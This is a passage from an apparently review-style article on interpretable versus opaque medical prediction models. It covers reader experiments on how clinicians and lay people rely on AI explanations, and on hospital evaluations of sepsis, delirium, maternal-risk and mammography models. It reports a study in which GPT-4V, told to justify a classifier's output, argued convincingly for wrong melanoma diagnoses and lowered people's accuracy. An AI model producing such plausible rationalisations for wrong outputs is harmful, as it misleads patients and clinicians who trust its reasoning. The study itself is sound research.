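The heart disease figures vary by 0.01 to 0.03 between runs, and Liyanage and Thayasivam got 0.887 when they trained the additive model themselves. The methods therefore differ little, apart from XGBoost, which scored lower at 0.851.

The transplant study is the most informative. Pigot and colleagues used the records of 50,356 heart transplant recipients in the United States. They trained models on transplants from 2000 to 2016, tuned them on those from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on 9,255 from 2020 to 2022. The best opaque model, XGBoost, had an AUROC of 0.646 for predicting death within a year, and the explainable boosting machine had 0.647. Another additive model, which learns each curve with a small neural network, had 0.615. Any loss of performance from using an interpretable model can therefore depend more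 on which one a team picks than on interpretability itself.

All five full nomograms that Pigot and colleagues derived from opaque models kept more than 90% of their source model's advantage over chance, as the team had required in advance. The nomogram from the neural network scored 0.646, against 0.645 for the network itself. But it has 30 terms, ten of which combine two measurements, so few doctors could take it in at a glance.

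Shortening the nomograms to between 5 and 11 terms reduced their accuracy, and none of the short versions passed. After the team relearned the curves of the remaining terms from the patients' outcomes, two of the five passed. An 11-term nomogram derived from XGBoost then matched its source model at 0.646, but an 8-term one derived from a random forest fell from 0.642 to 0.624.

All of these transplant models are weak. The records probably lack much of what decides whether a patient survives, so an opaque model had few complicated patterns to find. The models also predict death rather than a diagnosis. The study supports the claim that readable models can match opaque ones on tables of clinical measurements, but it provides no evidence about scans. For images, Tapli and colleagues report that concept bottleneck models are often less accurate than opaque classifiers. Accuracy can fall sharply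 when the list of signs is short, as in the bird experiment, where it dropped from 73% to 48%.

Selbæk and Hammer draw another conclusion from their results, suggesting that a doctor could have the accuracy of the opaque model and lose little understanding. They turned SHAP explanations of the opaque models into curves and used the sum of the curves as a predictor, which had an AUROC of 0.895. The explanations thus contained nearly as much information as the additive model. But the curves reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the opaque models' outputs. The remaining fifth includes the combinations of measurements that make these models more accurate, and for a particular patient it could have decided the answer.

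### Whether a readable model is worth a loss of accuracy

Rudin argues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2019) that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is mostly a myth for tables of meaningful measurements. Developers who can read their model find and fix errors in the data, so it may end up better than an opaque one. She adds that when many different models predict almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She therefore proposes that nobody use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well, especially since explanations of opaque models can misrepresent how the models work.

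The argument from many models is limited because a simple, accurate model may exist without anyone finding it, and there is less reason to expect one for scans. The argument is also weak in small cohorts. With 80 patients, a huge number of models have scores that no test could tell apart, so some readable model will always tie with the opaque one, as will several readable models that contradict one another. These ties result from the small cohort and are little evidence of which model would do best on new patients.

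In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend accepting a less accurate model if it is interpretable. A model helps patients only if doctors use it and understand its output, and doctors may prefer one they can interpret. Suppose doctors alone detect 75 of 100 cancers. An opaque model would raise this to 90 if doctors always followed it, but they follow it only 40% of the time, so they detect 81. An interpretable model would raise it to 85 if always followed, and doctors follow it 80% of the time, so they detect 83.

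The conclusion depends entirely on those invented rates of use. If doctors followed both models every time, the readable one would miss five more cancers in every 100. Doctors may trust an opaque model after good results in trials, as they trust some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. They may also follow a readable model when it is wrong, because its reasons sound sensible. Only experiments with clinicians can show how large these effects are.

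In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote argues that opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients, or harder for clinicians to make good decisions with it. He considers models that are interpretable by design the most promising answer. His argument is compatible with degrees of interpretability. Strong interpretability would mean that a person can follow every step from input to output, as with CURB-65. Moderate interpretability would mean following the steps that matter for the decision, as with a concept bottleneck model whose first stage is a deep network. For a scan, moderate interpretability may be the most that anyone can get, and a radiologist who can check the margin of a lump in the image may not need to know how the network detected it.

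A moderately interpretable model can give false reassurance, because concept leakage occurs in the part that the doctor can't see, and the readable part looks the same with or without it. A developer who claims moderate interpretability therefore has to test whether the readable steps determine the output.

### Do interpretable models overfit less?

A short model has fewer weights to estimate, which helps limit overfitting. In the transplant study, weakening the penalty on the neural network's nomogram beyond a certain point added only terms for pairs of measurements. These terms raised the AUROC on the training patients but not on the tuning patients, a clear sign of overfitting.

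The shorter models were also better calibrated. Pigot and colleagues report the calibration slope, which is below 1 when a model's predictions are too extreme, as happens with overfitting. On the test patients, the slope was 0.74 for the neural network, 0.73 for the random forest and 0.81 for XGBoost. For the short nomograms with relearned curves, it was 0.97, 0.91 and 1.02. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression with 22 variables and more than 32,000 training patients also had a slope of 0.81. Transplant practice changed after 2018 and the patients in the test years were sicker, so the patterns in the older data had probably weakened.

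Interpretable models can be large. An additive model of ten measurements with five weights per curve has 50 weights. At about 40 patients per weight, the estimate for a fairly strong model, it would need 2,000 patients, while a logistic regression on the same measurements would need 400. The explainable boosting machine in the transplant study had 42 terms, most of them whole curves or grids. The first stage of a concept bottleneck or prototype network is as flexible as any other deep network and can memorise 80 patients just as easily. Labels for clinical signs may help a little, since each image then provides several training targets instead of one.

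A readable curve can be pure noise, like the memory clinic's rule about long pauses. Suppose another clinic measures one blood protein in 30 people and flips a coin to decide who counts as sick. It sorts the people by protein level, splits them into five groups of six, and plots the share of sick people in each group. Each share has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so the lowest share will typically be near 25% and the highest near 75%. If the middle group happens to have the highest share, the doctor sees a hump and may well think of a reason for it. The drop in risk for pneumonia patients over 100 may be a real example of such noise, since few people reach that age.

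The clinic can check for a false hump by refitting the model on bootstrap samples of the 30 people and drawing all the curves on one chart. A hump caused by noise will often move or disappear.

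## Experiments with clinicians and patients: what explanations change

The argument for accepting a less accurate but readable model relied on invented figures for how often doctors would follow it. Experiments can measure how often they do. Researchers ask people to diagnose cases with and without a model's help. Because the researchers know the correct diagnoses, they can include cases that the model gets wrong.

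An explanation is supposed to make people accept a model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Suppose doctors must decide whether each of 100 patients has a disease, and the model is right about 80 of them. The figures below are invented.

| | Correct when the model is right (80 patients) | Correct when the model is wrong (20 patients) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
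| Doctors follow 90% of outputs, right or wrong | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Doctors follow more of the correct outputs only | 72 | 14 | 86 |

Total accuracy rises in both of the lower rows, but in the middle row the doctors make 12 new mistakes on the 20 patients the model got wrong. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following wrong advice when they would have been right on their own, and under-reliance means ignoring correct advice. Trust is distinct from reliance. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the model, and the rating can rise while accuracy stays the same.

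### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment in this section, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under another title. They showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. They chose the images so that every participant saw ten that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong.

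Each participant received one of four forms of help: the model's prediction with its confidence, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images from the training data, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. On average, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Form of help | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
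| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the four forms of help, those that raised accuracy more when the model was right also lowered it more when the model was wrong. None of the explanations helped people notice errors better than the prediction alone did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published version, reports the same pattern for written explanations, which raised accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when the model was wrong.

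The written explanations still produced the best overall score, because the model was right about 83% of the images. If the changes per image stayed the same, written explanations would beat the bare prediction whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. But if overfitting left the model only 50% accurate on new patients, a persuasive written explanation would do more damage than the bare prediction, lowering people's accuracy by almost 4 points instead of 3.

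These results are partly due to how the team produced the explanations. An image classifier made the diagnosis, and the team instructed GPT-4V to explain it. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V argued for the wrong diagnosis. For one harmless but unusual mole, it cited the lack of symmetry as a sign of melanoma. The similar images all had the diagnosis the classifier predicted, so they could not provide evidence against it either. The experiment shows how people respond to plausible arguments for a model's output, but it provides little evidence about explanations that reveal how the model reached that output.

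People were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists had rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the classifier was right, written explanations led to higher accuracy than heat maps or similar images, most clearly when the dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. When the classifier was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

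### Primary care physicians

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: typing in up to three possible skin diseases for each of 12 photographs, without a list of options. Their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% with it. When the model was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any form of help.

Physicians may have resisted the model's errors, as the researchers conclude, but an accuracy of 11.5% could not fall much. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one has followed bad advice without lowering their score.

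To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the team also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the model more. This comparison is fairer, but its measure of deference is flawed. The team called participants deferential if they were correct only on images that the model also got right. On the mole task, a person who ignored the model and flipped a coin would meet this definition about a quarter of the time, by misjudging both of the images that the model got wrong. Less skilled people therefore tend to look more deferential even if they ignore the model. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had lower accuracy before seeing the model's output (65.8% against 72.5%).

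The physicians also often ignored correct advice. The model was right on about 79% of the images they saw, so always copying its answer would have more than doubled their score of 33%. When the researchers counted all three of a physician's diagnoses, accuracy with help reached about 60%, which suggests that many listed the model's answer second or third. Their caution would have been sensible in practice, because the model averaged only 48% accuracy across the four main diseases in its own tests, and the researchers had selected the images to make it look better.

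The study provides no good evidence that written explanations made physicians more or less accurate than a bare prediction did. On average, accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and by 17.7 with the written explanation, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two gains and correctly notes that the difference is not significant. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article on the published version, writes that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, which is true of the averages. The preprint's abstract describes physicians as "benefiting irrespective of AI accuracy", although its detailed results show no significant gain when the model was wrong.

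The explanations may also have helped physicians judge when they were likely to be right. With a written explanation, physicians who were more confident tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), while without help confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08). This matters because a doctor who knows when they are unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

Some participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the model's output, and others saw the output first. Among physicians with written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the output came first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so the difference amounts to about four people.

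### Accuracy, confidence and trust among specialists

Earlier experiments had tested explanations on doctors working in their own field. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Regulators had recently called for explanations as a safeguard against model errors. Each clinician saw three predictions from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one, and about half also saw heat maps. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

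Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a better explanation into the model. Their concept bottleneck model diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two signs of it, then listed the signs in words and outlined them on the image. The team tested it with 116 clinicians, who worked first without help, then with predictions alone, then with predictions and explanations. In a follow-up, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved version with 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements.

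*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a similar experiment with heat maps, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans.

| Average accuracy | No help | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
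| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, 2025 | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Most of the change in clinicians' accuracy came from the prediction. Adding an explanation raised accuracy by one to three points, and the gain was not significant for the biased model, the 2024 melanoma study or the brain scans. With the biased model, the explanation recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians had lost. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heat maps may have offset more than half of the harm or none of it. Clinicians could see that the model was using the bones, but they had to work out for themselves that this made the prediction unreliable.

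In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%, but their accuracy by less than one point. With explanations, clinicians also agreed with the model's wrong predictions slightly more often (67.9% versus 63.0%), though this difference could be due to chance. Their trust ratings were almost identical whether the model displayed high or low certainty (6.95 and 6.96). The ratings depended far more on whether the model agreed with them, averaging 7.55 when it did and 4.8 when it didn't. Higher trust alone therefore doesn't show that doctors can tell good predictions from bad ones.

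The 2025 study did find a significant gain in accuracy. Chanda and colleagues suggest that this was because the model was more accurate, participants had fewer additional tasks, and the software displayed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them. The gain of 2.8 points is small, equal to less than half an image per dermatologist out of 16. Accuracy improved for 34 people, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

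The design also makes the cause uncertain, because every dermatologist saw the same images twice, first with predictions alone and later with explanations. A second look could have improved their answers by itself, and no group saw the images twice without explanations. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely to matter much, because radiology studies have found that doctors rarely remember images they have seen before.

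The eye tracking showed that the dermatologists spent more effort when they disagreed with the model, whether or not they saw explanations. With predictions alone, their eyes stopped on an average of 14 points when they agreed with the model and 20 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 17 and 23.

Eye tracking of doctors in intensive care gave a similar result. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) studied 19 physicians during simulations in which some of the recommendations were unsafe. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not look noticeably more at any of the four types of explanation when the recommendation was unsafe. Their ratings of how useful an explanation was also did not match how long they looked at it.

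### Explanations that clinicians prefer

A SHAP chart, which divides a prediction among the patient's measurements, is often the easiest explanation for a developer to produce from a table of data. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested such charts on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. The clinicians decided each case, saw the model's advice and decided again. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with a SHAP chart. Trust, satisfaction and ease of use all correlated positively with acceptance.

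Such studies usually measure acceptance by how far people move towards the advice. If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the model advises four and the surgeon settles on three, the surgeon has moved halfway. That is an improvement if the patient needed four units, but a mistake if two were right. Higher acceptance therefore shows that the wording was persuasive, as GPT-4V's explanations were to lay people, but not that it improved decisions.

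People may respond to the form of an explanation more than to its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method that measures how much the output changes when one input is missing. Members of the public and medical students reported understanding and trusting the simpler method more. When the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between text from the simpler method and SHAP charts, so the text format probably explains the preference.

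Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) strongly supported SHAP charts, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Another approved of a chart because it ranked a blood marker for heart failure first, as they would have. But an overfitted model can also match a doctor's expectations, as the memory clinic's rule about long pauses did.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

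Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. The short answer gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list gave five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with a brief justification for each. The step-by-step answer explained the reasoning behind a single diagnosis. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 published cases, which included CT or MRI scans, and typed in their diagnoses.

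| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy (first answer) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last row does not support this well, because radiologists with step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those with the short answer. The list was clearly worse on this measure, perhaps because seeing five diagnoses made radiologists less likely to consider others. But GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, so its errors may have been more convincing in some formats than in others.

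Much of the benefit may have come from better diagnoses instead of better explanations. GPT-4 was right on 16 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 with the short answer and 13 with the list. On the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison excludes the cases where help made the most difference. A separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The evidence that such reasoning helps radiologists is therefore promising but mixed.

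GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have scored higher by copying its answers. But a hospital can't know in advance whether the same would be true for its own patients.

### Short tasks and unusual cases

Participants in these experiments judged about 6 to 25 cases each, usually without real patients. Cinà and colleagues defend post hoc explanations partly because users can learn how they fail, but people have little chance to learn this from 12 photographs when the model got only two wrong. Over-reliance could also grow with time, because a doctor who has seen a model give 500 correct outputs may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who first used the model ten minutes ago.

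The mix of cases was also unusual. Half the images in the 2025 melanoma study were melanomas, compared with 22% in the collection they came from. Even that collection contained only moles that someone had thought worth a biopsy, while most moles in a clinic are clearly harmless. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the predictions came from a biased model, far more than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. Such mixes let researchers study errors with few participants, but the resulting average accuracy doesn't apply to a clinic.

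Working conditions also differed. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 experiment in radiography, participants looked at X-rays on their own devices and could not go back to an earlier image until the end of the examination. Xu and colleagues' physicians had no medical history and could not examine the skin. With less information than usual, people could rely on the model more than they would with a real patient. The 2026 systematic review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

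Accuracy also treats all errors alike, so in the mole experiment a missed melanoma counted the same as a false alarm. Most of the improvement came from harmless moles that people would otherwise have called cancer. The physicians could recommend a biopsy or a referral to a dermatologist. A wrong first diagnosis followed by a referral might do the patient no harm, but none of the experiments tracked patients to find out.

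## Hospital data and randomised trials: how models perform in use

To find out whether a model helps patients, researchers need data on real patients, which are messier than a set of photographs with known answers. Doctors may disagree about who was sick. Each hospital treats a different mix of people, and its equipment and habits change. Doctors also act on the model's output, which alters the records that researchers later use to judge it.

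### Uncertain diagnoses and changing hospitals

No single test can confirm sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital record software, offers a model that predicts it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan got much worse results from the model than Epic had, partly because they defined sepsis differently. The researchers considered Epic's definition, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

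The kind of definition the Michigan group prefers can also miss cases of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require organ damage together with a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected when doctors ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, they therefore counted the patient as not having it, and any alert from the model as a false alarm.

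Doctors' reactions to the model can also distort its score. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look more accurate. But if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition and a useful alert looks like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with sepsis stayed about the same after hospitals switched to the newer model, which is reassuring, although the two effects could have cancelled out.

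Equipment and treatment change over time, which researchers call drift. A new scanner can alter the contrast of every image a hospital takes, so a threshold chosen on the old images may no longer be suitable. The chest X-ray classifier's threshold for oedema failed in a similar way at Stanford. Drift can also weaken the patterns a model has learned, as probably happened to the heart transplant models after 2018.

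### The same model with fewer sick patients

Developers often train and test models on groups in which half the people are sick. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients.

| Share of patients who are sick | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged patients who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
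| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The last column is the positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged patient really has the disease. It follows from the odds of disease before the test:

$$\text{odds after a positive result}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

When a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags a patient, the odds that the patient is sick are multiplied by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. If 1% of patients are sick, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, so about one flagged patient in twelve is sick. For half of the flagged patients to be sick at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.1%.

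This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new group, but they often change. Patients at a general clinic tend to have milder disease, which is harder to detect, while patients at a specialist hospital may have several illnesses that resemble one another. Epic's first sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

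### Testing at another hospital

The simplest study design applies a finished model to records from somewhere else. Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, reports how one model performed on the Asian datasets its developers had used and on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. The model sorts pregnant women by risk using age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature. It combines a random forest, boosted trees and a support vector machine, with a logistic regression to weight their outputs.

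| | Internal validation | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.964 (0.955–0.972) | 0.865 (0.822–0.905) |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency | 4.5 points | 23.4 points |

An AUROC of 0.865 is still respectable. The loss of calibration is more serious, because the risk a nurse sees on the screen would be off by more than 20 percentage points on average. At the same specificity, the model would also miss about 25 of every 100 high-risk women instead of 4. Recalibration can correct the predicted risks by adjusting them to match local frequencies, but it cannot improve how the model ranks patients.

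The model's ranking was worst among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, where the AUROC was 0.581. This group had only about 127 women and the interval is wide (0.430 to 0.732), so the model may have done anywhere from no better than guessing to much better.

Overfitting explains at most some of these results. Models trained on one public collection reached an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, and models trained on another reached 0.816. That gap is as large as the headline drop, so the choice of training data mattered a great deal. Logistic regression also lost less performance than the complex combinations.

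Public collections of this kind can contain many duplicate records. The team removed 1,987 before running its comparison. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* found 562 repeated readings in a collection of 1,014, enough for a random split to cause serious leakage.

Not every model performs much worse at a new hospital. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that uses hospital records and clinical notes to identify older patients at risk of delirium, a sudden state of severe confusion. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a later study that ran the model live at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining it. The AUROC was 0.91 there and 0.94 at the original hospital, and the study covered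 33,095 admissions in all.

The patients at the second hospital were older and had different illnesses and rates of dementia, so testing the model there was a meaningful check. But both hospitals belong to the same health system, and their staff may write notes in similar ways. A hospital outside that system, with different forms and abbreviations, would be a harder test for a model that reads notes.

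### What changes after a hospital switches a model on

The delirium model was in daily use, so researchers could also compare the hospitals before and after its introduction. At the first hospital, an alert sends a specially trained team to assess the patient. The monthly rate of detected delirium there rose from 4.4% to 17.2%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Mount Sinai Deploys AI Model to Improve Delirium Detection*. At the second, it rose from 9.2% to 19.6%.

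A before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from everything else that changed. Danford (2025), in *Study*, reports that the average hospital stay at the first site rose from 6.78 to 13.11 days after the model was introduced, and that the researchers attributed this to sicker patients. That is plausible, but sicker patients also develop delirium more often, which would explain part of the rise in detection. At the second hospital, the patients admitted before the model was introduced were older, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

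The figures from the second hospital are also hard to reconcile. Only 25.9% of flagged patients had delirium. If 19.6% of all patients had it, flagged patients were only slightly more likely than average to have it. With an AUROC of 0.91, this could happen only if the model flagged about three quarters of the ward. More probably, the detection rate is based on a smaller group, such as the patients staff assessed.

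Selective assessment can also inflate a model's score. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have delirium and a model flags 120 of them. The team confirms all 120, while ward staff notice only 20 of the other 80. The records then contain 140 cases, and the model appears to have caught 86% of them when it really caught 60% of all cases. The size of this error depends on how carefully ward staff check the patients the model doesn't flag.

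Yesil notes that the study at the second hospital did not show shorter stays or fewer complications. A rise in diagnoses may lead to better care, but is not evidence that care has improved.

### Epic's sepsis models

Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, is the best-documented case of a model that hospitals adopted before outsiders had tested it. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) summarises the Michigan evaluation, which covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold tested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That is roughly 7,000 flagged stays, about 840 of which involved sepsis, and another 1,700 sepsis cases that went unflagged.

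Later evaluations had similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies covering 922,754 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Across eleven sets of results the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital could not have predicted its own result from the average.

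Wong and colleagues point to Epic's definition of sepsis, its limited range of hospitals and its use of antibiotic orders as an input, rather than to small cohorts. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the order adds little to what the doctor knows. This is the same kind of leakage as predicting kidney disease from creatinine.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of a penalised logistic regression, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site to the score that caught 60% of cases.

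| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site. It still did fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. But a hospital could not safely copy another's settings. A threshold of 37 suited Emory but would have missed many more cases in Michigan.

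The detection rate is lower when it includes the excluded patients in the last row of the table. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all cases. The model caught 60% of the other 70%, which is 42% of everyone with sepsis.

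An AUROC for whole hospital visits also measures performance on an easier task than the one a nurse faces. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and an evaluation by visit typically keeps only the highest one. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Judged by stay, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave about 6 false alerts for each true one. When they tested, for every hour of every stay, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

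One reason for the difference is that half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so they had few chances to trigger a false alert, while half of those with sepsis stayed nearly a week. The hourly method also compares patients at the same point in their stay, so the model's score does not benefit from most sepsis appearing soon after arrival. Wong and colleagues got higher figures, 0.75 to 0.85, when they scored individual predictions over the next 12 hours. This is probably partly because they used locally adjusted versions and did not average hour by hour.

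Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later ones in patients who went on to develop sepsis.

The Boston hospitals ran the model without showing doctors its scores, so doctors' reactions could not have inflated the results. Its AUROC by stay was within the range from the four systems where alerts were live. This is some evidence that doctors' reactions had not greatly inflated the results from those four systems, although the Boston hospitals used the unadjusted version. Neither study measured whether patients fared better, and Wong and colleagues say their design could not show an effect on deaths.

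### A randomised trial of 106,000 women

A randomised trial avoids the weakness of before-and-after comparisons because chance decides who gets the model, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, including changes that nobody recorded. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of such a trial in Swedish breast screening.

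Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial of AI-supported mammography screening assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports. In the AI group, software sorted the scans so that one radiologist read some and two read others, and it also helped the readers detect suspicious findings. Hall's (2026) *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0.

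| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were the trial's main outcome because a cancer that screening missed may grow in the meantime. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an effect of the software, which the trial did not establish. The trial showed non-inferiority, meaning that AI did not raise the rate by more than the researchers' preset limit of 20%. A 12% reduction amounts to so few cancers that a trial would need more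 than a million women to have a good chance of confirming it.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity counts only the cancers that were eventually found. The rates imply that screening detected about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, which fits the 29% increase reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Adding the interval cancers gives 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.7 without.

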